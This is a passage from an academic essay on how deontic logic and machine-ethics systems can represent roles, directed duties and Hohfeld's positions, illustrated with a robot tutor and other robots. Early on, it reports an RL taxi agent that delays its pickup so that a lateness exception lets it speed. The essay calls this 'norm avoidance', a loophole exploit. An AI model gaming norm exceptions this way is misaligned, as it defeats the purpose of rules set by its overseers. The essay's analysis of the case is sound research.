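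The program settles the debate by accepting every argument that nothing attacks, rejecting the arguments they attack, and repeating with those that remain. If there is a parking spot nearby, the program rejects the objection about taxis and keeps the ban. If two arguments attack each other, it can use a fixed ranking of the parties to decide between them.

Alcaraz tested the agent in a simulated town on a ten-by-ten grid. It learned to avoid violations while earning 77 of a possible 79 points. In another version, a simulated operator sometimes insisted on the speed limit even when an exception applied, and the agent learned to obey. An agent that could tolerate one violation took a short cut across the pavement.

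In a further version, the norms allowed a taxi to speed if it had a passenger and was running late, which the program treated as true in the evening. Waiting before the pick-up carried no penalty in this version, so the agent waited until evening and then sped. Alcaraz calls this norm avoidance. The agent broke no norm, but it had made itself late, and the exception was presumably meant for taxis that could not avoid being late.

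Waiting for a norm to lapse is sometimes acceptable. Jesse's tutor does this if it explains question 7 the day after the exam. Whether waiting is acceptable depends on the norm's purpose, which the agent's two estimates do not include.

This design does include roles. In the test program, the entry "role(taxi)" makes an exception to the ban on stopping. It works like any other argument, such as the one about parking, and describes the vehicle without reference to anyone else. The police and the taxi company also have roles, but only as sources of arguments about the norms. The design represents the passenger, the one person the taxi serves, as an item to pick up and put down.

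After training, the operator can remove the models of the interested parties, which keeps their private information out of the vehicle. The agent then has only its learned estimates. A tutor trained this way would refuse Jesse's request with no stored reason to give. Alcaraz suggests reconnecting the models after an accident so that investigators can see which norms applied, but Jesse would need the reason at the time of the refusal.

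### Whether the reasoning is fast enough

Some engineers worry that logical reasoning about norms is too slow for a robot that has to act at once. Alcaraz makes this complaint about Jiminy, an earlier advisor that also simulates a debate between interested parties, because Jiminy does its heavy computation while the robot is running.

The available timings suggest that whether speed is a problem depends on the design. In the hospital case, Furbach and colleagues found that the prover Hyper took 0.048 seconds for the proof itself, but 2.596 seconds including conversion into its input format. A rival program, Pellet, took 2.548 seconds. A delay of two and a half seconds would be awkward in a conversation and dangerous in traffic, and this example has only two robots and four codes. But engineers can run such a check before the hospital switches the robots on, when the delay doesn't matter.

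A robot that consults its rules while it works needs a faster answer. Troquard and colleagues proved that working out whether a duty follows from a set of SLEEC rules is coNP-complete, even if every condition and duty is a single letter or its negation. Every known method can therefore take exponentially longer as the number of letters grows. The curtain rule has six letters, so a computer can check all 64 combinations of true and false almost instantly. Sixty letters would give more than a billion billion combinations, though modern solvers usually need to examine only a tiny fraction of them. Troquard and colleagues identified a class of rules with a guaranteed fast method, but the curtain rule falls outside it, and they report no running times.

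The time Alcaraz's method takes to settle a debate grows much more slowly. On an ordinary laptop processor, it took 6 milliseconds on average for a graph of 2,000 arguments and 13,000 attacks, not counting the time needed to turn camera images into arguments. The trained agent only compares its estimates, without running the debate. Its training took about ten minutes for a very small town and must be repeated when the norms change, since the agent can't follow a norm that was not part of its training. A school that changed its exam rules could edit a SLEEC rule in a moment, but it would have to retrain an agent like Alcaraz's.

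So speed does not rule out explicit norms, including norms about relationships, at least for norm bases of moderate size. In a class of 30, a norm about one person has 30 instances, while a norm about what one person owes another has 870, one for each ordered pair. That is still fewer than the 2,000 arguments in Alcaraz's test, although a real norm base would contain many such norms.

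## What is lost when a role is only a condition on a norm

A norm needs a separate instance for each ordered pair of people only if it depends on who they are to each other. Critics of deontic logic could argue that O, P and F can't capture this dependence:

1. A deontic operator applies to one sentence, or to one kind of act.
2. The same act can be forbidden to someone in one role and permitted to someone in another.
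3. The operator therefore does not record the role, and some other part of the formula must show the difference.
4. So deontic logic cannot express roles.

Step 3 follows from the first two steps, but step 4 doesn't follow from step 3. The word "not" also applies to one sentence and has no place for a day of the week, but we can still write "it is not raining on Tuesday" because the day is part of the sentence being negated. Similarly, a role could be part of the sentence after F or a condition before it. The operator doesn't express roles, but to prove that the whole language can't, a critic would have to show that no other part of the formula can express them.

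The larger claim holds in SDL, because SDL represents each basic sentence as a single letter with no parts. But for the same reason, SDL cannot refer to exams, rooms or times either, so the problem isn't specific to roles. A critic who thinks roles are special must show that something is lost when a role is written in the same way as an exam.

One could also dispute step 2 by denying that the two acts are the same. "The robot gives Riley an order" and "Riley gives the robot an order" are different sentences, so F can apply to the first and not the second without any mention of roles. But if Riley and the robot swap jobs, the forbidden act becomes permitted even though the sentence describing it hasn't changed, so the logic needs something other than the names to represent who supervises whom.

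### Whether the relationship changes the judgment

Earp, McLoughlin and colleagues (2021) tested a claim close to step 2 in *How social relationships shape moral wrongness judgments*. They first asked 423 Americans, a sample nationally representative for age, race and gender, to rate how far each of 20 relationships should serve care, reciprocity, hierarchy and mating. Negative scores meant that the relationship should not serve that function. On average, boss and employee scored 85 for hierarchy, 8 for care and −92 for mating, while housemates scored 87 for reciprocity and −4 for hierarchy. When the researchers grouped relationships with similar scores, teacher and student, boss and employee, and parent and young child all fell into the same group.

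The researchers then chose 12 everyday acts that weaken one of these functions, such as walking away from someone who is crying. They randomly assigned each of 1,320 other Americans one of ten relationships and asked how wrong each act would be within it. Each person judged only one relationship, so nobody was prompted to compare relationships.

On their own, the first group's expectations explained 30% of the variation in the second group's judgments, compared with 8% for how likely people thought the act was in real life. Genetic relatedness did not significantly predict how wrong the acts seemed, and neither did social closeness or interdependence, as rated by a third group of 85 people. A 2024 correction changed several of the paper's statistics but not its conclusions.

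The study has some limitations that matter here. The teacher-student relationship was among the 20 in the first part but not among the ten in the second. Expectations about reciprocity did not predict which relationships people would judge alike. Most differences between relationships were subtle, which the researchers attributed to their choice of mild acts.

In their later paper on AI, Earp and colleagues report that a 2025 follow-up, also in the United States, again found that these expectations predicted moral judgments better than closeness, interdependence or relatedness did. An independent group, Ding, Fu and colleagues (2025), tested the broader idea in China in *Do Social Relationships Influence Moral Judgment?* They asked 454 Chinese adults to imagine being wronged themselves, for example by someone who gives them only half the pay after they do 80% of a job. Participants judged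 parents least harshly and salespeople most harshly, and the difference between those two was the only significant one among the four relationships tested. In a second study, with 236 students and a wider range of offences, participants again judged parents least harshly, with an average of 5.37 on a seven-point scale of wrongness, but judged superiors most harshly, with 5.61. A third study compared 301 Chinese and 273 American participants and found that the relationship mattered more to the Chinese. These studies did not measure what people expect each relationship to do, so they support the general idea but do not replicate the American work.

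A difference of a quarter of a point adjusts a judgment without reversing it. Step 2 requires a change from forbidden to permitted, and the experiments did not measure judgments about permission. The best support for Step 2 is still plain cases, such as who may give orders to whom. The experiments do show that the relationship affects judgments of many ordinary acts, even when nobody draws attention to it.

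People also differ in how much weight they give to relationships. *Impartial beneficence predicts greater and more uniform concern* (2025) reports three studies of 1,716 Americans. Those who strongly endorsed the view that we should help everyone impartially expected more care in distant relationships than other participants did, and about as much in close ones. A robot that learned its norms from them would presumably draw fewer distinctions between roles.

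### Four ways to write one norm

Suppose a school has the norm that a teacher must not give a student answers during an exam. The school has three tutors, one of which is Jesse's robot, and 27 students, nine for each tutor. These 30 agents form 870 ordered pairs, and in 27 of them the first agent teaches the second.

| Encoding | The norm | What 30 agents require |
|---|---|---|
| One letter | F a | One entry that applies to nobody in particular, or up to 870 entries |
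| Context predicate | ExamWithStudent → F g | One entry for each relevant kind of situation |
| Quantified rule | For all x and y: Teaches(x, y) ∧ Exam(y) → F Gives(x, y) | One rule and 27 facts about who teaches whom |
| Indexed operator | For all x and y: Exam(y) → F₁(x, y) Gives(x, y) | One rule, 27 facts, and a new operator for each role |

In the first encoding, a stands for "a teacher gives a student an answer during an exam". Nothing connects a to "the robot gives Jesse the answer to question 7", so the robot can't apply the formula. To make it usable, a designer needs a different letter for each pair of people. The school would need 27 prohibitions, one for each tutor-student pair, and a norm that applied between any two people would need 870.

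The second encoding treats "being with a student who is taking an exam" as a kind of situation, and g stands for "the robot gives the answer". One entry is enough as long as the robot deals with one person at a time. But when Jesse and a colleague who is marking are both in the room, the robot may tell the colleague and must not tell Jesse, and g does not specify who receives the answer. Finer situations help only a little. Five roles that may each be present or absent, and an exam that may or may not be running, give 64 combinations, none of which shows which person holds which role.

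The third encoding uses variables. Teaches(x, y) means that x teaches y, Exam(y) means that y is taking an exam, and Gives(x, y) means that x gives y an answer. One rule covers all 870 pairs, and the robot applies it to Jesse by substituting itself for x and Jesse for y. The robot still has to store who teaches whom, but it can use those 27 facts for every other norm about teachers too.

Once formulas can contain variables and "for all", no mechanical procedure can decide in every case whether one formula follows from others. With a fixed list of agents, however, a program can replace the rule with its 870 instances and treat each as an ordinary propositional formula. This takes 1,770 propositional letters: 870 for who teaches whom, 870 for who gives whom an answer, and 30 for who is taking an exam. If the program is also given a list of who teaches whom, it needs only 27 of the instances.

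The role's position in the formula also matters. The rule keeps Teaches(x, y) outside F, so the prohibition applies to whoever teaches Jesse. A designer might instead write F(Teaches(x, y) ∧ Gives(x, y)), which forbids the combination of teaching Jesse and giving Jesse the answer. A tutor could then comply by resigning and then giving Jesse the answer. Keeping the role outside F avoids this loophole but brings back the familiar problems with the conditional arrow, so it would be better to store the condition and the prohibition as a pair, as input/output logic does.

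The fourth encoding attaches the role-holder to the operator. F₁(x, y) means "forbidden to x as y's teacher", and F₂(x, y) might mean "forbidden to x as y's friend". The norm no longer needs the condition Teaches(x, y). Instead, a separate principle connects each operator to what the robot should actually do. For F₁, the principle is that if x teaches y, x should not do anything forbidden to it as y's teacher. A school with ten roles needs ten operators and ten such principles, and someone has to choose the axioms for each operator.

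### Four hard cases

#### Two roles towards the same person

Suppose the school also appoints Jesse's robot tutor as a counsellor in whom students can confide, and Jesse tells it about copying some coursework. The robot must report copying as a tutor and keep confidences as a counsellor. If r stands for "the robot reports Jesse", its norms yield both O r and O¬r, which axiom D rules out.

With single letters, the robot derives the contradiction but has no record of where either half came from. Contexts don't help, because "with a student" and "with someone who confided in me" both describe the situation. The quantified rules produce the same contradiction, but one rule depends on Teaches and the other on Counsels, so a program can trace the conflict to the two roles. A designer can then make the rules defeasible and rank them.

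Indexed operators describe the robot's predicament better. O₁ r and O₂ ¬r are consistent, because being obliged as a tutor is different from being obliged as a counsellor. But the robot must still either report Jesse or not, and the operators don't help it choose. If the connecting principles turn both duties into plain obligations, the contradiction returns. If the principles allow exceptions, they need the same priorities as the quantified rules.

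As in other conflicts, the designer has to rank particular norms rather than whole roles. For example, the duty to report might outweigh confidentiality when a student has copied an entire exam, but not when a student admits to being unhappy at home.

Holding two roles doesn't always create a conflict. In an example from Earp and colleagues, people are likely to blame a mother who doesn't feed her hungry child, but unlikely to blame a restaurant owner who doesn't feed a hungry customer who can't pay. If the customer is the owner's child, she holds both roles and has a mother's duty to feed the child. Her role as owner only weakly permits her not to, meaning that none of the owner's norms forbid it, and a weak permission gives way to a duty. A robot that treated this gap in the owner's norms as an express permission would wrongly find a conflict.

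#### A role that ends midway

Suppose the robot stops being Jesse's tutor at noon, an hour before the exam ends. A prohibition stored as a single letter stays in force until someone deletes it. With the quantified rule, deleting the fact that the robot teaches Jesse removes every norm that depends on it. This is convenient but removes too much, because a former tutor who knows the answers should still not reveal them to Jesse. The designer needs another norm, perhaps one that covers anyone who has seen the paper, or a condition that refers to past roles. The indexed operator has the same problem, because "as Jesse's teacher" no longer describes the robot. None of the four encodings represents time, so the designer has to add it to each.

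#### A new role-holder

If a substitute robot takes over the class, a designer using single letters must write nine new prohibitions for this norm, and nine more for every other norm about tutors and students. The quantified rule stays the same, and replacing nine facts about who teaches whom is enough to give the substitute all of a tutor's duties. The indexed operator also carries over if its index is a variable rather than the old robot's name. The context predicate needs no change because it never identified the tutor, so it also doesn't distinguish a substitute from a visitor who happens to be in the room.

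#### A refusal that gives the role as its reason

When the norm is written with a single letter, the robot can only refuse, without giving a reason. With a context predicate, it can cite the exam. With the quantified rule, it can also say "because I am your teacher", since the proof of the prohibition includes the fact that the robot teaches Jesse, and a program can turn that line of the proof into an explanation.

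This explanation is still misleading if the norm base also forbids everyone else from helping a candidate. A program can check for this by removing the fact about the role and trying to derive the prohibition again. If the prohibition still follows, the robot should mention the exam and leave out its own role.

The check is less useful when several conditions are all necessary. Removing either Teaches(x, y) or Exam(y) blocks the prohibition, and nothing in the rule marks one as the reason for it and the other as the occasion when it applies. Suppose the robot's nine students are exactly the people in room 12. A rule about people in room 12 would then forbid the same acts today, but "because you are in room 12" would be a poor explanation. The designer has to choose the condition that matters, since logic and today's facts do not distinguish them. People seem to make this choice from an early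 age. Mammen, Köymen and Tomasello, in *Young children's moral judgments depend on the social relationship between agents*, found that six-year-olds expected a thirsty child's parent to help more than they expected another child to help. Children also gave more reasons such as "she has to help" when the helper was a parent.

A logician could label certain conditions as roles so that the robot can prefer them in its explanations, and Wen, Han and Williams's format gives roles a separate place. This adds little to the quantified rule and doesn't need a new deontic operator.

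### Whether relations between agents are enough

The quantified rule handles most of these cases, so a defender of deontic logic can argue that roles never posed a special problem. A role is a relation between agents, and logicians have long been able to write conditions on relations.

Odelstad and Boman (2003), in *Algebras for Agent Norm-Regulation*, work this out for a team of robots that collect nuclear waste on a grid. Each robot has a protected area of nine squares, and the norms govern how far two areas may overlap. One of them is that if the areas of two robots don't overlap, the robot about to move may not make them overlap by two or three squares. With Lap₀(x, y) for "the areas of x and y overlap by no squares", and so on, they write:

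Lap₀(x, y) → ¬May Do(x, Lap₂(x, y) ∨ Lap₃(x, y))

The rule holds for every other robot y, so the designers don't need to rewrite it when another robot joins. Do(x, q) is a stit operator and means that x sees to it that q. May is the permission operator and applies to the whole sentence after it. Both operators come from Kanger's work. Odelstad and Boman stress that they care about the norms' form, not their content. The form doesn't require the relation to be spatial, so Teaches(x, y) would fit as well as Lap₀(x, y).

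Their method can also give different roles different positions towards the same outcome. An agent can see to it that q, see to it that not q, or stay passive and do neither. Each of the three may be permitted or not, which gives eight combinations. Kanger's axioms exclude the one that permits nothing, and Lars Lindahl listed the other seven as the types of one-agent position. If q is "Jesse has the answer", four of the types might apply at the school like this:

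| Role towards Jesse | May bring it about | May stay passive | May prevent it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tutor, during the exam | No | Yes | Yes |
| Invigilator, during the exam | No | No | Yes |
| Visiting inspector, during the exam | No | Yes | No |
| Tutor, the next day | Yes | Yes | No |

The invigilator, who supervises the exam, must stop other students from whispering the answer. The tutor may stop them but need not, and the inspector must not intervene. Fq alone would not distinguish between the three roles, but a rule for each role can assign the right position.

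In this algebra, a norm for a broad group also holds for every narrower group within it. If staff may not reveal answers, and every tutor is a staff member, tutors may not reveal them either. Odelstad and Boman can therefore often recover a whole system from a smaller set of basic norms. The drawback, as with SDL's arrow, is that exceptions can't override a general norm, so the designer has to write the exceptions into the norm itself.

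Odelstad and Boman describe an abstract design for idealised robots. In *That's Mine! Learning Ownership Relations and Norms for Robots*, Tan, Brawer and Scassellati (2019) give norms with relational conditions to a real Baxter robot that picks up, collects and throws away objects. One norm, "forbid trash if ownedBy any", means that the robot must not throw away anything that somebody owns. Here "forbid" is a relation between an action and an object, not an operator in front of a sentence. For everything else, the robot follows the closure rule.

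The robot stores each ownership relation as a probability. If it assigns a 75% probability to a wallet belonging to Alexis, and Alexis is the only person it is tracking, it assigns the same probability to being forbidden to throw the wallet away. It follows the norm if this probability is above a threshold the user has set.

The robot can learn its norms from examples. In a simulation with 20 blocks and three owners, the researchers told it what it could do with half the blocks. It then predicted what was permitted with 94.5% accuracy if it knew all the owners, and 84.2% if it was unsure of them. Assuming everything was allowed would have been 58.3% accurate. When the simulated robot had to clear away every block except those protected by norms it didn't yet know, it made 6.3 mistakes on average, compared with 15 for a robot that assumed everything was allowed.

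The robot can also infer a relation from a prohibition. If its only norm about throwing things away forbids doing so with owned objects, and someone tells it not to throw away a mug, it infers that the mug has an owner. Similarly, if a colleague tells a robot tutor not to give a newcomer any answers, the robot could infer that the newcomer is a student, though it would be wrong if the colleague had some other reason.

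In a video demonstration, a role ends midway. The robot has learned that an object belongs to Xuan, and when Jake asks it to throw the object away, it refuses and apologises. Jake then claims the object as his alone and asks again, and the robot complies. It stopped refusing because one fact changed, and nobody had to edit a norm. But the robot accepted Jake's claim without checking it, and a tutor that did the same would give the answers to any student who claimed to be a marker.

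These two works refute the claim that a language with deontic concepts cannot express relations on which norms depend. They are weaker evidence about what robots had done with roles before Wen wrote in 2021, because Odelstad and Boman's relations are distances, and ownership ties a person to a thing rather than to another person. Still, the logic that expresses "Casey owns this mug" can also express "the robot teaches Jesse". Tan and colleagues acknowledge that their robot lacks norms for agents other than itself, norms that involve time (such as those about borrowing), the rights and duties of owners, and a way to settle conflicts between norms.

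### What a list of conditions leaves out

A condition switches a norm on or off, but the expectations that Earp and colleagues measured come in degrees. A designer can largely solve this by giving each norm a number for its strength. The ratings may also allow a more compact way to store these numbers. The researchers began with 86 acts, and storing a number for each act in each of the 20 relationships would take 1,720 entries. A robot could instead store four scores for each relationship and four for each act, 424 in all, and estimate how wrong an act would be from how badly it damages the functions that the relationship is supposed to serve. The estimates would often be off, because people's expectations explained only 30% of the variation in their judgments. They would also reproduce people's expectations, which Earp and colleagues warn in their paper on AI may not be desirable.

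Storing the purpose of a relationship would help with a more serious gap, which is that the robot can't handle requests no norm covers. Suppose Jesse asks the tutor for a hint instead of the answer, and no norm mentions hints. The condition Teaches(robot, Jesse) is true, but nothing about hints follows from it, because the robot knows only the norms that someone has attached to the role. A human teacher could reason that the role is meant to help Jesse learn and that an exam is meant to show what Jesse can do alone, and so would refuse the hint during today's exam and offer it tomorrow.

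Wen wants a robot to reason this way, by considering whether an act is benevolent given the robot's roles towards the people the act affects. She proposes representations of agents, roles, relationships and actions to support this reasoning. She contrasts her approach with DIARC, a software architecture for robots, which in 2021 checked only whether an action, or a state it would immediately bring about, was on a list of forbidden ones. A defender of quantified rules can reply that a role's purposes are just further norms, such as one that obliges a teacher to help students learn. That may be so, but the notation only makes it possible to express such norms, and someone still has to write them and rank them against the rest.

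The quantified rule also does not specify who would have a complaint if the tutor gave Jesse the answer. Jesse appears in the rule as the recipient, but the people wronged would more likely be the other candidates, who do not appear in it.

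## Duties owed to someone and powers that come with a role

A promise is a simpler example than an exam of how a norm can leave out the person to whom a duty is owed. Suppose the robot tutor promises Jesse's father that it will stay behind and explain question 7 to Jesse. Let h be "Jesse gets the explanation", and let E[t] be the stit operator for the tutor, read "the tutor sees to it that". The duty is then O E[t] h. This formula includes the tutor, who bears the duty, and Jesse, who benefits, but not the father, to whom the promise was made. The formula would be the same if the tutor had made the promise to Jesse or to the head of the school.

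The difference matters when plans change or the tutor forgets. The father can release the tutor from its duty by ringing to say that he will explain the question himself, but a passing colleague cannot release it by saying "don't bother." If the tutor forgets, it owes the father an apology, and he is the one who can complain. Because the tutor owes the duty to him, this is a directed duty, and he is the counterparty.

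Confidentiality raises the same problem. Suppose Jesse tells the tutor about a medical condition in confidence, and a teacher later says, "It's all right, you can tell me." The tutor's norms need to specify that only Jesse can give that permission. If the norm simply forbids telling anyone, the tutor will keep the secret even after Jesse has agreed to share it. A designer could add "unless Jesse has agreed" to this norm, but every promise, debt and secret would need a similar exception. It is simpler to store with each duty the person it is owed to, and add one general rule about who can release whom.

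*The Order of Physical Law* (2025) calls obligation in deontic logic "fully equivalent in definitional terms" to a duty in Wesley Newcomb Hohfeld's legal theory. This is right about how the concepts define one another, since in both systems a permission is the absence of a contrary duty. But Hohfeld's duty is always owed to someone, and the deontic obligation operator, O, cannot specify to whom.

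### Hohfeld's eight positions

Hohfeld, an American jurist, complained in two papers of 1913 and 1917 that lawyers used the word "right" for several different things. He distinguished eight positions, which form four pairs. Each pair describes a single relation between two people from both ends. Suppose Riley supervises Sam, a human employee. (Whether a robot could have claims of its own is a separate question.)

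| One person has | The other has | Between Riley and Sam |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Duty | Sam has a claim that Riley review Sam's work each year, and Riley has a duty to Sam to do so |
| Privilege | No-claim | Sam may skip the office party, and Riley has no claim that Sam attend |
| Power | Liability | Riley can assign Sam a filing job, and Sam is open to acquiring that duty |
| Immunity | Disability | Sam is safe from acquiring a duty to babysit Riley's children, and Riley is unable to create one |

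Hohfeld called the members of each pair correlatives. "Liability" here means only that someone else can change your position, and the change may be welcome. Riley's power to grant a day off also makes Sam liable in this sense.

Some positions are also opposites. Riley has a disability wherever Riley lacks a power, and Sam has a privilege wherever Sam lacks the contrary duty. For example, Sam has the privilege of skipping the party when Sam has no duty to attend it. Sergot notes in *Normative Positions*, as Stig Kanger and Lars Lindahl had earlier, that this makes the scheme uneven. A claim and its duty concern the same act, while a privilege and its no-claim concern opposite acts.

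A privilege is a weak permission relative to one person. Markovich (2019), in *Understanding Hohfeld and Formalizing Legal Rights*, illustrates this with Hohfeld's example. X owns a salad and signs a contract with Y never to eat it. X no longer has the privilege of eating the salad toward Y, but still has it toward everybody else. Standard deontic logic (SDL) can't represent this, because it makes eating the salad either permitted or forbidden, without reference to a particular person.

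*Contracts for Interacting Two-Party Systems* (2012) reports that earlier work had trouble with directed permissions because they had no clear counterparty. According to the paper, permission is easier to understand for acts that need both parties at once. Hohfeld's salad example suggests that, more generally, the counterparty of a privilege is whoever lacks a claim against the act.

A privilege does not protect its holder from interference. Sam is free to leave the party because Riley has no claim that Sam stay, but so far nothing forbids Riley from hiding Sam's coat. Markovich therefore represents a protected freedom, such as freedom of speech, as a claim against everyone else that they not stop the person from acting. *Harnessing Higher-Order (Meta-)Logic to Represent and Reason with Complex Ethical Theories* (2019) defines a claim right in a similar way, as an obligation on every individual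 not to interfere. This obligation is not represented as owed to anyone, and the right-holder appears only in the description of what others must not interfere with. The definition suits a right against everyone but not the father's claim, since only the tutor made him a promise.

Hohfeld treated a right against the whole world as a large set of separate relations. A landowner, for example, has a separate claim against each other person that they stay off the land. In the school's group of 30 agents, such a right consists of 29 claims.

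### Putting the counterparty into the operator

Kanger had tried to express one person's claim with ordinary obligations on the people involved. The logician David Makinson pointed out that each of those obligations might be owed to somebody else. Herrestad and Krogh (1995), in *Obligations Directed from Bearers to Counterparts*, dealt with this loss of direction by giving O a place for the bearer and a place for the counterparty. With the indices in square brackets, their definition is:

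O[i→j] E[i] p means O[i→] E[i] p ∧ O[→j] E[i] p

The left half of the conjunction means that i has a duty to see to it that p. The right half means that i owes it to j to do so. Herrestad and Krogh also kept the plain operator for duties that may have no counterparty.

A definition that splits a duty into who has it and who is owed its fulfilment can still identify the wrong person as the one owed. Suppose the head promises some parents that the tutor will stay until five, and the tutor owes the head a duty to stay until five. Then the tutor has a duty to stay, and the parents are owed that it stays. The definition therefore implies that the tutor owes this duty to the parents, though only the head promised them anything. Markovich avoids this problem by taking the operator with two indices as basic.

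In her logic, each ordered pair of agents has its own set of ideal worlds. O[t→f] p is true if p holds in every world that is ideal with respect to what the tutor owes the father. Axiom D applies only within each pair, so if the tutor promises the father that it will stay and promises a colleague that it will leave, the two duties are consistent. They would contradict each other only if the tutor owed both to the same person.

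Like the operators indexed by role, this doesn't tell the tutor whether to stay. For this reason, Rong and Ding (2025), in *A discrete-time temporal deontic STIT logic based on interpreted systems*, index only the bearer of a duty. They agree that an operator faithful to Hohfeld needs a second index for the counterparty, because that is the person who is wronged, or should be compensated, if the bearer fails. But they consider the addition technically trivial without axioms that determine what an agent ought to do, all things considered, from its duties to different people, and they leave those axioms to later work.

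The existing proposals for connecting directed duties to plain ones also disagree. For Herrestad and Krogh, a directed duty includes a plain duty of the bearer, so the tutor's two promises would contradict each other if plain duties obey axiom D. Markovich equates a plain duty not to do something with a duty owed to everyone not to do it. If the same holds for duties to act, a promise to the father alone gives the tutor no plain duty to stay. Neither proposal provides a way to weigh one promise against the other.

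Rong and Ding are right that an index without axioms adds little to the logic. It can still be useful to a robot as a record of whom to ask for a release and whom to apologise to. Combined with quantified conditions, it also supplies what the exam rule left out:

For all x, y and z: Teaches(x, y) ∧ Exam(y) ∧ Exam(z) ∧ y ≠ z → O[x→z] ¬Gives(x, y)

A tutor x now has a duty to every candidate z other than y not to give y an answer. If all 27 students are sitting the exam, leaking an answer to Jesse wrongs the other 26.

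The contract software format in *Automated Consistency Analysis for Legal Contracts* (2025) already stores a debtor and a creditor for each claim. When a warranty triggers a further claim for performance, that claim takes its debtor and creditor from the warranty, so nobody has to enter them again.

### Control or benefit

A designer who uses directed duties must decide to whom each duty is owed. Legal philosophers have two main theories of who holds a right. On the interest theory, usually traced to Jeremy Bentham, a right protects an interest of its holder. On the will theory, associated with Kant and H. L. A. Hart among others, the holder is the person who controls the duty, for example by waiving it. Deontic logicians make a similar distinction between benefit and claimant theories of the counterparty.

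Under both theories, a debt is owed to the lender, who benefits from repayment and can cancel the debt. The theories differ on the tutor's promise. The father can release the tutor, so on the will theory the tutor owes the duty to him. Jesse gets the explanation, so on the interest theory Jesse has at least as good a claim as the father. The theories also differ on the exam rule, which protects the other candidates even though none of them can permit the tutor to leak the answer to Jesse. Only the school could change the rule, so on the will theory the tutor would owe this duty to the school.

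Each theory has awkward cases. A small child can't waive a duty, so on a strict will theory the child has no claims against a care robot. The interest theory gives claims to too many people unless its defenders limit it. If parents buy coffee while the tutor keeps Jesse late, the café benefits from the tutor's promise, but the tutor owes the café nothing.

Makinson's definition of the counterparty belongs to the claimant tradition. It says, roughly, that x owes y a duty to do something exactly when, if x does not do it, y has the power to start legal action against x. Markovich discusses two faults in this definition. The first arises if "if" is read as the ordinary arrow of propositional logic. The condition is then true whenever x does the thing, so people would owe one another everything they actually do. The second, which Sergot noticed, is that anybody can start legal action against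 anybody, although they will lose without a genuine claim.

Markovich's own version adds a necessity operator, □, and replaces the power to sue with a claim against the courts. With j for the judiciary and c for "the failure is compensated", it is:

O[x→y] E[x] p ↔ □(¬E[x] p → O[j→y] E[j] E[x] c)

x owes y a duty exactly when, by legal necessity, x's failure to fulfil it would give the judiciary a duty to y to make x compensate for the failure. She leaves out the power to sue partly because children have rights even though they can't exercise such powers. The formula risks an infinite regress, because a court that neglects its duty would need another court to correct it. She follows the system of appeals upwards and stipulates that the regress stops at the highest court.

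This account covers only legal duties. No court will make the tutor compensate Jesse's father for a forgotten explanation, so a robot's designer would need a different response, such as an apology or a new appointment.

Markovich calls the choice between claimant and benefit theories artificial and notes that it has made no difference to the formulas. O[x→y] does look the same on either theory, but the choice affects whom a designer names as the counterparty. If the norm base lists Jesse as the counterparty and lets every counterparty waive a duty, the tutor could break its promise to the father with Jesse's consent. A safer norm base would record separately who can waive a duty and who is wronged if it is broken. MacDonald, in *Contextualising Hohfeld's Analysis of Rights*, attributes many objections to Hohfeld to this dispute, and argues that an interpretation centred on the institutions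 behind rights avoids them.

### What two people may do about the trash

Kanger and Lindahl took a different approach to Hohfeld's scheme, using a version of SDL combined with the stit operator to list every consistent arrangement of what two agents may do. Lindahl's seven positions for a single agent, mentioned earlier with the waste-collecting robots, belong to this theory of normative positions.

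Let q be "the trash is outside", and consider Riley and Sam. If the trash is outside, there are four possibilities for who brought that about: both of them, only Riley, only Sam, or neither. If it is inside, there are the same four possibilities for who kept it there. A normative position specifies which of these eight possibilities are permitted. Since each is either permitted or not, there are 2⁸ = 256 combinations. SDL excludes the one that permits nothing, leaving 255.

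Sergot gives this figure for his extension of the theory. Lindahl had 127 because he didn't distinguish between the two cases in which neither agent does anything, which leaves seven possibilities and 2⁷ − 1 positions. He also had a coarser list that considers each agent separately. Seven positions for Riley and seven for Sam make 49 pairs, but 14 are inconsistent, such as the pair in which Riley must get the trash outside and Sam must keep it in. That leaves 35. Kanger's original analysis had 26.

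Such a list makes it easier to see what a rule leaves open. "Sam must take out the trash" doesn't settle whether Riley must do it as well, may do it, or must leave it to Sam. Sergot has built a program that helps designers work through such questions. His version also covers more than two agents, and duties that belong to a group. For example, O(E[r] q ∨ E[m] q) means that Riley (r) or Sam (m) must take out the trash, without obliging either in particular.

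But none of the 255 positions specifies who Sam owes the duty to or who can cancel it. Sergot acknowledges that the theory leaves out both the counterparty and Hohfeld's idea of power, and he presents it as one component of a theory of rights.

### Why a stranger's order creates no duty

Riley and a visitor in the corridor each tell Sam, "Take out the trash." Only Riley's instruction gives Sam a duty, even if the visitor's is just as loud and clear.

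The usual explanation of institutional power uses constitutive norms, also called counts-as rules. For example, a registrar's declaration counts as marrying a couple. In 1996 Andrew Jones and Marek Sergot introduced a conditional for such rules, A ⇒s B, which means that A counts as B in institution s. An agent has an institutional power if something the agent does counts as the agent bringing about a further result.

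Let w be "Sam hears the words 'Take out the trash'". The derivation for Riley is:

1. E[r] w ⇒office E[r] O[m→r] E[m] q. In the office, Riley's saying the words counts as Riley's giving Sam the duty.
2. E[r] w. Riley says them.
3. In the office, E[r] O[m→r] E[m] q. From lines 1 and 2.
4. In the office, O[m→r] E[m] q. From line 3, because whatever an agent sees to is the case.

When the visitor, v, says the words, E[v] w is also true. But the office has no rule under which the visitor's saying them counts as creating a duty, so no duty can be derived. The phrase "in the office" also limits the duty Riley creates to one under the office's rules. An order to falsify the accounts might create such a duty without creating a moral one.

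Having a power is different from having a permission. As Markovich reports, Makinson observed that someone who acts without permission can expect a sanction, while someone who acts without power does not perform the act at all. Suppose the company forbids supervisors to assign work on Sundays but still expects employees to do whatever work their supervisors assign. If Riley assigns Sam a job on Sunday, Riley breaks the rule, but Sam still has to do the job. The visitor may be permitted to say "take out the trash", but saying it creates no duty. A robot that checks only whether an act is permitted would miss this difference.

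Power needs a narrower definition than the ability to change someone's duties. If the visitor spills coffee on the stairs and cleaning is part of Sam's job, Sam now has a duty to mop them. The visitor has changed what Sam must do but has not exercised a power over Sam, because the spill only met the condition of a duty that Sam already had.

A sceptic can say the same about Riley's order. Perhaps Sam has a standing duty to do whatever a supervisor asks, and Riley's words only meet its condition:

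For all x, y and every task k: Supervises(x, y) ∧ Orders(x, y, k) → O[y→x] Does(y, k)

For a robot with a fixed list of tasks, this rule works about as well as the counts-as rule. The visitor doesn't supervise Sam, so the visitor's words create no duty for Sam. This rule works less well for acts that create powers. Suppose Riley puts Sam in charge of the interns for a week. Sam can now give them duties, though nobody has a new duty yet. The norm base needs the new fact that Sam supervises the interns, and it can derive this only from a rule about what counts as putting someone in charge. Counts-as rules are therefore still needed to determine when roles begin and end.

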